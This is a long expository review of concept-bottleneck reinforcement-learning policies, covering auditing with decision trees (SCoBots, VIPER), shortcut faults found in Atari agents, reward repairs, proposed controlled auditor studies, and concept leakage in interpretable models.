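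Because g is frozen while f learns, reward can't distort the concept values, and there is no λ to tune. But f can still adapt to g's mistakes. In Pong, a policy trained with 1,000 concept labels earned nearly full reward despite a concept error of 65%. Some of those errors may have been near misses, but a policy can evidently play well even when most of its concept values are wrong.

Suppose g always places the ball ten pixels too low. The action head learns to aim ten pixels above the stated height, so the agent still plays perfectly. An auditor who reads the concept layer gets the wrong height, and correcting that height makes the agent miss.

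Ye and colleagues also tried replacing the human labeller with GPT-4o, a vision-language model OpenAI released in 2024. It was effective in some tasks and unreliable in others. Current models would probably do better, but the labels a model gives the frames also determine in practice what each concept means. If the model consistently mislabels whether a door is open, g will learn the same error, and testing g against more of the model's labels will not reveal it.

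### Concepts that nobody named

Some researchers avoid labelling by learning the categories during training. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, trained agents to play Go on a small 7×7 board and then froze the network that processes the board. A clustering method sorted the network's internal features into 64 groups, and a new policy learned to play from the group number alone, which carries at most 6 bits. One agent restricted this way won 99% of its games against GnuGo, a standard Go program, about as many as without the restriction.

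Pravetz then tried five other cluster numbers in each of 500 board positions, and the agent's move changed 69.4% of the time. In another test, the agent made random legal moves whenever the board fell into a chosen cluster. For cluster C16, which covers 15.4% of positions, this cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. For C47, the most common cluster at 33% of positions, the win rate fell by only 9.4 percentage points.

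The numbers are striking, but the policy's only input is the cluster number, so overriding it must change some moves unless the policy plays the same way in every position. The random-move test shows that play in C16 positions matters for winning, but not what those positions have in common.

The win rates are also weak evidence that the clusters capture strategy. Another agent assigned every position in play to one cluster and still won 98% of its games, because GnuGo handles some fixed patterns of play badly on such a small board. In the Atari game Breakout, the same method produced agents that were no better than random. The right move there depends on the ball's velocity, so two frames that look alike can require opposite moves.

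In research on teams of agents, interpretation tends to come after training. In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained agents for battles in the game StarCraft. Each agent summarises what it has seen as a small set of learned vectors, which the paper calls concepts, and uses them to estimate the value of each action. To interpret the concepts, Sun and colleagues measured how strongly each one affects the reconstruction of each observed feature, such as a particular enemy's state. They then assigned every feature to a different concept so that the total strength was as high as possible. This procedure always returns an assignment, even if the best match is poor.

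In one battle, Concept 9 became much more active as the team began a counter-attack, and Sun and colleagues describe the concept as "associated in this run with a specific enemy unit". The qualifier "in this run" matters because another training run might represent that enemy with a different vector or spread it over several. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) interprets one randomly selected concept over a single episode, using three features, including health and distance to the enemy. It explains an agent's high early contribution as "likely due to being attacked", which may be right but was fitted to that one episode.

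### Why a causal handle is not a meaning

If overwriting a value changes what the agent does, the auditor can influence the agent's behaviour through that value. But the value has a meaning only if it tracks something a person can recognise, including in situations nobody has checked.

Suppose a Pong agent sorts frames into clusters and moves its paddle up whenever a frame falls into cluster 7. Overriding any frame's cluster to 7 always makes the paddle rise. An auditor looks at 100 frames from the cluster, sees the ball above the agent's paddle in 90 of them, and names the cluster "ball above". But the opponent's paddle is high in all 100, and the cluster may track that instead. The auditor can't settle this by overriding the cluster, because the paddle rises whichever name is right. To decide, the auditor would need frames in which the ball is above the agent's paddle and the opponent's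 paddle is low.

The names may not last, either. Pravetz repeated the clustering from different random starting points, and the results scored 0.21 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement. A more lenient measure gave 0.59, and Pravetz argues from this that the strategic content is stable even though the cluster numbers are arbitrary. That may be right, but an auditor who has worked out what C16 stands for would probably have to check again after retraining.

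An auditor can use an unnamed cluster such as C16 to change the agent's behaviour, but not to notice or correct a misperception, because nobody can say whether a position ought to belong to it. Named concepts can be checked. If a policy outputs "ball above" while the ball is below, the auditor has found an error and knows the right value.

When concepts are named before training, an auditor can test whether each concept's value matches what its name describes, and whether the action head uses that value as the name implies. Zabounidis and colleagues checked how the action head used concepts by forcing them to particular values. Defenders tagged far more often when "within range" was set to yes, and they moved left to intercept when the attackers' strategy was set to "left". But a named concept's value can still be wrong, as in Pong, where the concept error was 65%.

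### What turns concepts into actions

A person could read the action head of Pravetz's policy in full. It receives only a cluster number, so it amounts to a table with 64 rows, each ranking the possible moves. However, nobody knows what the rows stand for. Most policies with named concepts have readable concept values, but a neural network turns those values into actions, so a person can't read the action head in full. Grupen's policy and that of Ye and colleagues both use such a network.

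The main alternatives are linear rules and decision trees. A linear rule scores each action with a weighted sum of the concepts, as in the toy Pong policy. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print one for Mountain Car, a task in which a weak engine has to rock a car back and forth to get it out of a valley. The rule uses only the car's position and velocity. With the car near the bottom, at position −0.5, it gives these scores:

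| Velocity | Push left | Coast | Push right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (moving right) | −0.53 | −0.08 | 0.60 | push right |
| −0.02 (moving left) | 0.71 | −0.98 | 0.27 | push left |

The car pushes in the direction it is already moving, which is the right way to build up speed. It does this because velocity has a weight of −30.8 in the score for pushing left and +8.2 in the score for pushing right, and these weights are the same in every situation.

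A decision tree chooses an action through a series of tests, such as whether the ball is more than ten pixels above the paddle. An auditor can explain any one decision by following a single path, but reading the whole tree is harder. The 769-node tree that plays perfect Pong contains 384 tests, although a balanced tree of that size would need only about nine of them for each move. Delfosse and colleagues chose trees for their Atari agents, which can be repaired only if someone can find the faulty test.

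In a neural action head, the effect of one concept depends on the values of the others. "Ball approaching" might raise the score for moving up in one situation and lower it in another, so an auditor can't read its effect from any single weight. For Pong's seven concepts and six actions, a linear rule has 48 parameters, while a network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,062. An auditor can see that the ball is approaching from above and that the paddle moved down without knowing why the policy chose that move.

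Being able to read a policy's concepts does not necessarily show which ones it relies on. Every concept in Grupen's cooking agents had a name and the researcher could read all the values, but he still had to intervene repeatedly to discover that the team relied on orientation. A linear rule would at least have shown which weights were close to zero. However, a network that ends with a linear layer may still have no fixed set of weights to read. In Sun and colleagues' network, an attention mechanism recalculates the importance of each concept at every step.

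### Measuring readability without readers

Studies with human readers are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements that could replace them. They trained roughly 40,000 simpler policies to imitate neural networks that already performed well. These policies were linear rules, ordinary decision trees, oblique trees (whose tests combine several inputs) and small neural networks. The tasks were simple control problems, simulated robot control, and Atari games with object lists as inputs.

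The policies were then rewritten as plain Python programs with every operation spelled out, because a single command from a software library can hide a huge calculation. Without this step, policies of the same kind got nearly the same score however many parameters they had.

Kohler and colleagues measured how long each program took to choose an action, as a proxy for the work a person would need to do the same. They also measured each program's size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. A large tree can choose actions quickly despite its size, because each decision uses only one path.

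The results broadly agreed with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. No single kind of policy balanced readability and reward best in every task. Small neural networks tended to earn the most reward in the simple control problems, while trees tended to earn the most in the Atari games.

These measurements show how much work it takes to read a policy, which is only part of understanding it. Replacing the variable name "ball_height" with "cluster_16" would make a program harder to understand but would hardly change its size or speed. Pravetz's 64-row table would score very well on both. The measurements also depend on where the program begins. Kohler and colleagues' Atari policies start from object lists, so the programs leave out the work of finding objects in an image. In a concept-bottleneck policy, a neural network does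 that work. Counting only the action head makes the policy look short and readable, but an auditor who suspects that a concept value is wrong must also examine the network.

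## Finding and repairing a faulty strategy: the Atari case

The Pong agent that watched its opponent's paddle came from Delfosse and colleagues' work on Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), presented at NeurIPS 2024. They made both the concepts and the action head readable. Their work is the clearest published example of using a bottleneck to find and repair a fault in a policy.

### From objects to relations to actions

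A SCoBot chooses an action in three stages. It first lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as type, size, colour, and current and previous positions. Fixed functions then turn these properties into relations, such as the distance between two objects along each axis or the speed of one object. Finally, a decision tree picks an action.

Suppose the ball in Pong is at vertical position 120 and was at 116 one step earlier, while the agent's paddle is at 100 and the opponent's is at 118. The ball is then 20 pixels from the agent's paddle and moving at 4 pixels per step, and the two paddles are 18 pixels apart. The tree could use either the distance to the ball or the distance between the paddles to decide where to move, and here the choice would make little difference because the distances are similar.

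The relations matter because each test in an ordinary decision tree compares one number with a fixed threshold. If the tree receives the distance between ball and paddle, one test is enough to determine which way the ball lies. With only the two positions as input, the tree must first locate the paddle roughly and then compare the ball's position with a threshold for that region. The paddle's position ranges from 34 to 190, and the paddle is 16 pixels tall. Dividing that range into ten bands of roughly the paddle's height takes nine tests, and each band needs its own test for the ball, so the tree needs 19 tests instead of one.

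When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees' scores fell in six of nine games. Neural action heads scored significantly lower in only one game, Seaquest. They depend less on the relations because a network can compute the differences itself. Relations also help the auditor, since a shortcut can appear as a single test on the distance between the paddles. But people choose the relation functions, and a faulty strategy that relied on a relation they had left out would be harder to recognise in the tree.

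### Turning a network into a tree

Trees are hard to train by trial and error, so Delfosse and colleagues trained a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, to choose actions based on the relations. They then used VIPER, the extraction method from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, to produce a tree that imitates the network.

Like other imitators, a tree that learned only from recordings of the network's play would soon reach situations the recordings do not cover. VIPER avoids this by letting the tree play during training:

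1. The network plays several games, and VIPER records each situation with the action the network chose.
2. VIPER draws a sample from the record, favouring situations in which a mistake would be costly, and fits a tree to it.
3. The tree plays. For every situation it reaches, the network supplies the action it would have taken, and VIPER adds these examples to the record.
4. After many rounds of the second and third steps, VIPER keeps the best tree.

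The weight of a situation s in the sample is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the network's expected total future reward from s, and Q(s, a) is its expected total if it first takes action a. The minimum is over all actions, so w(s) is the expected reward lost by making the worst possible move. With the ball far away, the best move might lead to an expected 5.0 points and the worst to 4.9, for a weight of 0.1. With the ball about to pass the paddle, the figures might be 5.0 and 4.0. The second situation then has ten times the weight, so more of the tree's tests go toward choosing the right action there.

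In the original experiments, this weighting made the trees much smaller. The tree that plays perfect Pong has 769 nodes, while the same procedure without the weights produced a tree with 7,967. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) found no such reduction in its own Pong experiments, and it warns that VIPER's trees can have too many rules for people to interpret. The trees it proposes instead can also test the difference between two inputs. With 64 nodes, they matched or beat the neural networks they imitated in six of eight Atari games.

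A program can also check a tree. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* includes a simplified version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The paper's method, VIPER, extracted a 31-node tree that scored perfectly in 50 test games. But a logic solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. The researchers added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in that region, and the solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The check took less than five seconds.

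This result is stronger than any audit by reading could give, but it required exact equations for the game and a precise definition of failure. The researchers had no such equations for Atari Pong. Even with them, proving that the agent always beats the standard opponent would not have shown whether it wins by watching that opponent.

### How well SCoBots play

Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games for 20 million frames, with three training runs per type of agent. They compared SCoBots with ordinary agents that receive four greyscale frames and use a standard image network. For the "guided" SCoBots, they deleted concepts they considered unimportant and, in some games, added their own rewards.

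| Game | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Pixel agent | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 23.1 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 68 | 20,182 |
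| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues describe SCoBots, the readable agents, as at least on par with pixel agents in every game and slightly better in five, including Boxing, though the Boxing result holds only for the unguided version.

The large leads in Asterix and Kangaroo show which agents learned more from 20 million frames of a harder version of the games, but they don't establish that those agents are better at the games in general. All the agents in the table played a recent version, which repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. On an older version without this feature, the same kind of pixel agent scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo.

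The guided Tennis agent scored exactly zero in every run, which is also suspicious. It may have found a way to avoid playing points at all, and a score of zero would still beat the human average.

### Finding the shortcut in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues explained a move by following the tree's path for one game situation. In their Pong example, the unguided SCoBot based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles. This was odd, so they looked more closely at the opponent. To measure how closely the opponent follows the ball, they let an agent make random moves for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions every ten frames. The correlation was over 99%.

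A single path through the tree shows how it chose only one move, so the researchers tested their suspicion by hiding the opponent. Both the SCoBot and the pixel agent dropped to the level of random play. Pixel agents trained with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm failed in the same way.

The researchers had also made importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's decision. The pixel agents' maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for a competent player. But the maps would look much the same whether an agent watched the opponent to decide where to aim, as a good player might, or used the opponent as a substitute for the ball. The tree showed the comparison that determined the move.

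The invisible-opponent test shows that the agents needed to see the opponent, though it probably exaggerates how much. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) reports that the SCoBot software replaces a missing object's values with zeros. A tree that used the opponent in only some of its decisions could therefore lose badly because it received a nonsensical value. Delfosse and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, in which the opponent stays visible but stops following the ball.

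### Was the fault previously unknown?

Earlier researchers had found strong hints of the Pong problem without using a bottleneck, although Delfosse and colleagues describe it as previously unknown. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues made importance maps of a Pong agent that won over 95% of its games. As the ball approached, the maps highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that worked against this particular opponent.

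In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Neuwirth and Riley (2021) trained pixel agents in their own version of Pong against an opponent that always tracked the ball. When they substituted a human, or an opponent that tracked the ball only part of the time, the agents played no better than at random. Neuwirth and Riley suggested that the agents were using the opponent's paddle as an additional sign of where the ball was. To help the agents, they made the ball three times as wide, and the resulting agent could compete against a person.

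So an auditor can discover this kind of shortcut by changing the opponent and watching what happens. The tree made this easier because an auditor could use it to guess which change to try and to identify the input to delete.

### Repairing Pong

Deleting the opponent from the object list and retraining the agent repaired the policy without hurting its play in ordinary Pong, where the average score went from 17.2 to 17.5. The new agent can't see where the opponent is, but it wins by hitting steep shots that the opponent has trouble reaching.

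This repair worked because the agent did not need the suspect input. In Boxing, a SCoBot that also relied too much on the opponent's position would still need that input. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents with object inputs on games with altered dynamics and found that switching to such inputs without deleting any is not enough either.

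The researchers also gave the agent an extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball. They intended this to speed up learning, because an agent that moves at random hits a winning shot only about once in 2,230 steps. With the extra reward, an agent early in training hit one about once in 820 steps. Agents trained this way also did not rely on the opponent, even though nobody had deleted it. In principle, the same reward could repair a pixel agent.

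### Kangaroo and Skiing: faults in the reward

The extra reward in Pong is one case of a general method. An expert chooses some concept values g_i, gives each a weight α_i, and adds their weighted sum to the game's own reward:

R_expert = Σ α_i g_i

Delfosse and colleagues used this to repair agents in two other games. Both repairs worked, but the bottleneck helped less in finding the faults than it had in Pong.

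In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her child from monkeys. Punching monkeys earns more points than climbing, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. The fault is in the scoring system. An auditor could notice the behaviour by watching a game and find the cause by reading the rules, without looking at the tree.

The expert reward encourages the kangaroo to run left on some floors and right on the others, with a smaller reward for moving up. Guided SCoBots trained with it completed the level every time, while the pixel agents and unguided SCoBots never did. But this reward almost specifies the route, so it is not surprising that the guided agents learned to follow it.

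In Skiing, the agent loses between three and seven points at every step, a penalty meant to encourage speed. It receives the reward for passing between pairs of flags only at the end of the run, so it is hard to tell which moves earned it. Pixel agents and unguided SCoBots both scored worse than random play, so the problem was apparent from the scores alone.

The first expert reward was based on the skier's distance to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between them and stay there. After the researchers added a reward for speed, it scored −6,530, 83% of the way from random to human play. The tree was useful for checking the result. In one situation, for example, it steered right because the left flag was more than 15 pixels away, which is a sensible reason.

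Named concepts made these rewards easy to write, since the expert could refer to "distance to flag" directly. But the training software can compute such a reward from the objects' positions even if the policy itself receives pixels. Delfosse and colleagues don't report training a pixel agent with the Kangaroo or Skiing rewards, so their comparison can't separate the benefit of the bottleneck from the benefit of the extra reward.

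### When the object list contains errors

In these experiments, a program read the objects from the game's memory with almost perfect accuracy, so the agents did not have to learn to recognise them. The first stage was therefore an input bottleneck.

To see how much this mattered, Delfosse and colleagues made the object list less reliable. They omitted each detection with 5% probability and added random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of three pixels along each axis. Agents trained this way did about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo.

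That is encouraging, but the test used neural action heads instead of trees. Trees might perform worse when an error puts a value on the wrong side of a threshold. The errors in the test were also random, which makes them the easiest kind to handle because they largely cancel out over successive frames. A real detector may make the same mistake every time.

Grandien and colleagues built a SCoBot with a detector that learned to find objects from unlabeled images. In Skiing, the detector mistook many trees for the player, and they judged it too poor to use. For Pong and Boxing, they extracted if-then rules with a method other than VIPER. They tried four configurations in each game, varying the network size and whether an expert had pruned the concepts. The best in Pong scored 14.4 with learned detection, but the other three scored below zero. In Boxing, the best rules scored 51.8 with learned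 detection, compared with 91.2 when the objects were read from the game's memory.

Detection errors can also mislead an auditor. If the detector labels a tree as the player, the policy may turn right because "the player" is far from the flag. An auditor who reads only the decision path will see a good reason for the turn, even though the turn is wrong.

### Who carried out the audit

Delfosse and colleagues designed the agents, chose the relation functions, read the trees, ran the tests and made the repairs. According to the paper's checklist, the work involved no research with human subjects. No independent auditor looked for the faults, and nobody tried to find them in a comparable policy without a bottleneck. The paper shows that the people who built the agents could find a real fault this way, but not how often other people would find one, how long it would take them, or how many faults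 they would miss.

The repairs also depended on someone knowing which concepts mattered. Before training the guided agents, the researchers deleted the concepts they thought unnecessary for each game. In Boxing, they removed previous positions, speed and velocity, which left the agent with no direct information about movement, and its score fell from 97.1 to 69.0. Grandien and colleagues also found that pruning in Boxing reduced the score of their best rules, from 91.2 to 67.2 with objects read from memory. Since a system's designers can misjudge which concepts a boxing game requires, an outside auditor working on a less familiar task probably will too.

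### What a controlled test would need

A controlled test would compare auditors who have a bottlenecked policy with auditors who have an ordinary one. Researchers would train both kinds of policy to similar scores and plant the same faults in each. For instance, they could plant the Pong shortcut by training against an opponent that always follows the ball. Some policies should have no planted fault, because otherwise an auditor who reports a fault in every policy would look successful.

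The auditors should not know which policies are faulty or what kinds of faults to expect, and whoever marks their answers should not know which policy each auditor had. The people who choose the concepts must not know the faults either, or they could include the relation that exposes each one. Some faults should lie outside the concept list, for example in the detector. Both groups of auditors need equal access to the game, including the freedom to alter it, since Neuwirth and Riley made a lot of progress with that alone. The researchers would then record how many faults each group found, how long it took, how many false alarms it raised, and whether its repairs still worked in altered games.

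The test would need more people than most such studies have recruited. If 50% of auditors found a fault in the ordinary policy and 80% found it in the bottlenecked one, it would take roughly 40 auditors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

No published study appears to have run this test on policies. Several studies have planted faults in ordinary agents to evaluate explanations of them. Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent for the game Breakout to rely on hint pixels that revealed an expert's preferred move. They showed videos of this agent and a sound one to 31 students, and 35.5% correctly judged that the sound agent had the more robust strategy. After the students saw importance maps, 58.1% did.

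*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) used a Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship but scored about as well as a normal agent. Sixty participants watched both agents and tried to identify the faulty one. They then saw examples of how a game situation would have to differ for the agent to choose another action. In the group that saw artificially generated examples, the share of correct answers rose from 57% to 90%, and 60% of participants also identified the specific flaw. In the group that saw the nearest matching frames from real games, the share fell from 63% to 47%, though that drop could be due to chance.

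An explanation, even a readable tree, might therefore do nothing for an auditor or even mislead one. The Space Invaders study also shows the value of a comparison group. Everyone saw the explanations second, so practice could have explained an improvement in one group, but the other group had the same practice and did not improve.

*Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) lacked this safeguard. It gave 15 experts 15 minutes to find planted faults in training code by hand, then counted how many more they found with a diagnostic tool. With more time, they might have found some of those by hand. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) did compare two tools for identifying faulty agents, one that let users search for particular behaviours and one that showed a fixed video summary. According to Rachum and colleagues, users of the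 video summary made better first guesses, and the search tool was more helpful only once users began to check their guesses.

The benchmark that Rachum and colleagues have designed would include several parts of a controlled test, with an AI coding agent as the auditor. It uses the same planted faults for every explanation method and includes a condition with no explanation. Extracting a tree with VIPER is fifth on their list of candidate methods, and they plan to begin with the first three or four. The benchmark applies its methods to existing agents and does not compare agents built with and without a bottleneck.

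They would score each repair by how much of the lost performance it restores:

repair score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

P is the agent's performance, and "clean" refers to an agent that never had the fault. For the Pong shortcut, the repair score works only if researchers measure performance in a version of the game where the fault lowers the agent's score, such as one with the opponent hidden. In ordinary Pong, the SCoBot scored 17.2 with the fault and 17.5 without it, so the denominator would be 0.3, and a chance difference of one point would change the repair score by more than 3. With the opponent hidden, the faulty agent scores about −21. If a sound agent scores about 17, the denominator is 38, and a one-point difference changes the repair score by less than 0.03.

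## How information gets past the concept layer

A SCoBot computes the distance between paddle and ball with a fixed formula, so the result contains only that distance. In a concept bottleneck, a trained network produces the values instead. Koh and colleagues chose the name "bottleneck" because the output depends on the input only through these values. But each value has many decimal places, and a network can use them to pass on information unrelated to the concept, which researchers call leakage.

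### A message in the second decimal

Suppose a Pong policy has the concept "ball above paddle" but no concept about the opponent. The ball is above the paddle, and the best action is to move up if the opponent is moving down and to wait if the opponent is moving up. The opponent moves in each direction half the time. The concept predictor gives "ball above paddle" a probability of 0.97 when the opponent is moving down and 0.91 when the opponent is moving up.

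Both values correctly indicate that the ball is above the paddle. But an action head that moves the paddle up when the value is above 0.94 and waits when it is below is responding to the opponent, which isn't on the list of concepts. An auditor who reads the values will conclude that the policy is responding to the ball. If the policy rounds its concepts, both values become 1 and the action head can no longer distinguish the two cases.

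Ragkousis and Parbhoo define the amount of leakage as

I(y; c_soft | c_hard) = H(y | c_hard) − H(y | c_soft, c_hard)

Here y is the right answer, in this case the best action, and H is uncertainty in bits. H(y | c_hard) is the uncertainty left when someone knows only the rounded concepts. In the example it is 1 bit, because the rounded value is always 1 and the two actions are equally likely. Someone who also knows the exact probability has no uncertainty left, so the leak is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. With rounded concepts, the exact and rounded values are the same, so the leak is zero.

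Joint training encourages a leak like this one. The usual loss for a concept that is true is −ln p, where p is the predicted probability. This loss is 0.030 at p = 0.97 and 0.094 at p = 0.91, so predicting the lower value in half the frames adds 0.032 to the average concept loss. If the policy learns from labelled actions, knowing the opponent's direction can reduce the action loss by as much as ln 2, or 0.69. The leak can therefore lower the total loss unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, is above about 22. Using 0.96 instead of 0.91 would add even less to the concept loss. Almudévar and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, a concept's unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy the training objective, which only requires that the concept be recoverable from the unit.

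The leak also makes corrections unreliable. An auditor who sees 0.91 and knows the ball is above the paddle might reasonably set the value to 1. But the action head treats any value over 0.94 as a sign that the opponent is moving down, so the policy moves up when it should have waited. Something similar presumably happened in the x-ray model whose error rose when Koh and colleagues supplied the true concept values.

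### Leaks about the task and about other concepts

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In concepts-task leakage, a predicted concept contains more information about the right answer than the true concept does, as in the Pong example. In interconcept leakage, a predicted concept contains more information about another concept than the true values would. For example, the predicted probability of "ball above paddle" might be slightly higher whenever the ball is approaching.

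A predicted concept value can carry extra information about both the answer and another concept. Parisini and colleagues trained models on an artificial task with two yes/no concepts, where the answer is yes if at least one concept is true. If concept 1 is false, the answer depends entirely on concept 2. In a soft model trained with a λ of just 0.01, the predicted value of concept 1 was a very strong predictor of both the answer and concept 2. Its distribution looked more like the answer's than concept 1's.

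Interconcept leakage is usually the less harmful kind. It stores the same information in several places, which can help a model cope with poor concept predictions but also makes the model harder to audit. If "ball approaching" is wrong and "ball above paddle" also encodes the error, correcting "ball approaching" may not change the action.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) treats side channels as another route for both kinds of leakage and argues that some leakage is useful when the concept list is incomplete.

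### The demonstrations of 2021

Two papers from 2021 established that leakage was a problem. One of them, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021), used importance maps to see which parts of a bird photograph affected each concept. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training, so pressure to name the species can't be the whole cause. In this dataset, all the training images of a species share the same concept labels, so a predictor that recognises the species can get the leg colour right without using the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also found that models could make predictions about a part of a bird without seeing that part.

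The maps are not strong evidence, and Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that existing mapping methods might be unsuited to concept bottlenecks. Their other experiment is more convincing. They trained x-ray models with only one of the ten clinical concepts at a time and compared them with a model that received the true value of that concept. With the tenth concept alone, the typical error was 0.80 using the true value and 0.44 for the jointly trained model, close to the 0.42 that joint training achieved with all ten. The jointly trained model's value for that concept therefore seemed to carry information beyond the concept itself. Sequential and independent training gave errors of 0.75 and 0.79, close to the error with the true value, which suggested that training the two parts separately would stop the leak.

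Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that information about the task can get past the concept layer even when the concept predictor is trained without the task labels. Their task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. They trained the concept predictor first, then trained a label predictor on its outputs. If those outputs had carried only the two concepts, the label predictor would have done no better than chance, or 50%, but it reached 69%.

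Information can get past the concept layer because a concept's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, so two images that are both clearly not a 4 can still get different probabilities. In this case, the "is a 4" value largely followed the direction along which the images varied most, with a correlation of −0.72. A model given only an image's position along that direction could correctly classify the digit as odd or even 86% of the time.

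Lockhart and colleagues repeated the parity test with a simple label predictor that looks up the three most similar training examples. It scored 67.3% with soft concepts and 50.5% with rounded ones.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested meaningless concepts. They made each one by splitting the space of possible images with a random plane and labelling one side "true" and the other "false", and they used up to 100 such concepts. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, using only images of 0, 1, 6 and 7.

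| Random concepts | Accuracy with yes/no values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that received every pixel scored 99%. Good performance is therefore no evidence that a policy's concepts are the right ones for its task, since a network with 100 meaningless concepts would have scored respectably here. A longer list of concepts also gives the network more room to pass on other information, even though it may seem more informative to an auditor.

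### Why rounding may not be enough

Lockhart and colleagues attribute leakage purely to soft concepts and say that rounding prevents it completely. Mahinpei and colleagues took the 78.3% in the table as a sign that even yes/no concepts can carry more information than intended. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. A rounded model can't leak by Ragkousis and Parbhoo's definition, because it has no soft values that could add information. However, the random concepts show that truthful answers to enough meaningless questions still narrow down which image the model was given.

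Joint training creates a more serious problem because the concept predictor is also trained on the task, and can learn to give wrong answers where they improve task performance. Parisini and colleagues say that hard models cannot leak, but by hard models they mean ones that have rounded concepts and independently trained concept and task predictors.

Suppose ten concepts are all true throughout a stretch of play in Pong. In every frame where the opponent is moving up, which is half of them, the predictor outputs 0 for one of the ten, cycling through them in turn. Each concept is still 95% accurate and every value is 0 or 1, but an action head that waits whenever it receives a 0 will wait exactly when the opponent is moving up.

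Ragkousis and Parbhoo's formula gives zero for this leak if c_hard stands for the rounded predictions. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, compare the predictions with the true concepts instead:

I(y; c_pred | c_true) = H(y | c_true) − H(y | c_pred, c_true)

This gives the full 1 bit. It is the safer definition for auditing a jointly trained model, though it requires true concept labels.

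Both formulas also count justified uncertainty as leakage. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which it was impossible to tell whether the concept held for examples from one of the two classes, so uncertainty about the concept was a clue to the class. Accuracy was 99.7% with soft concepts and 51.9% with rounded ones. A predictor that gave those examples a probability of 0.5 would be correct, but the formulas would still show a leak. A positive result gives an auditor reason to look further, but doesn't prove that the concept values are misleading.

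### Shuffling the concepts

One way to test for leakage is to retrain the model on concept labels shuffled among the images. The labels keep their overall frequencies but no longer describe the images they are paired with. If the model depends on what its concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance.

In November 2026, Park ran this test for *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, where chance is 1%. A jointly trained model with rounded concepts scored 1.0%, and a model that also represents correlations between concepts scored 5.0%. A label-free model scored 65.3%, almost the same as with the right labels. In the label-free model, a language model writes the list of concepts, and CLIP, an image-and-text model, scores how well each one fits an image.

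The label-free model computes 892 continuous values from an already very informative image representation and passes them on. Shuffling the labels turns those values into something like Mahinpei and colleagues' random concepts, and 892 of them are probably enough to preserve most of the information in the representation, almost regardless of what they are named.

The rounded model's result is encouraging because joint training could have taught it to pass extra information through wrong concept answers, and apparently it didn't. But a predictor can't learn anything about concepts from shuffled labels, so it may give nearly the same answers for every image. It could still leak information when trained on real labels. The test also can't check a policy that has already been trained, because it requires training a new one.

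### Swapping in the true concepts

An auditor can test an existing model by replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones. If accuracy falls, the label predictor was using information that the true values don't contain. In another of Park's experiments, on the ten-category CIFAR-10, substituting true values for 50 of the 143 concepts raised a rounded model's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.3% and lowered a label-free model's from 86.7% to 77.8%. Some of the label-free model's drop may come from the intervention itself. The model has no yes/no values to correct, so the intervention has to replace a continuous value with a typical one, which also removes legitimate detail.

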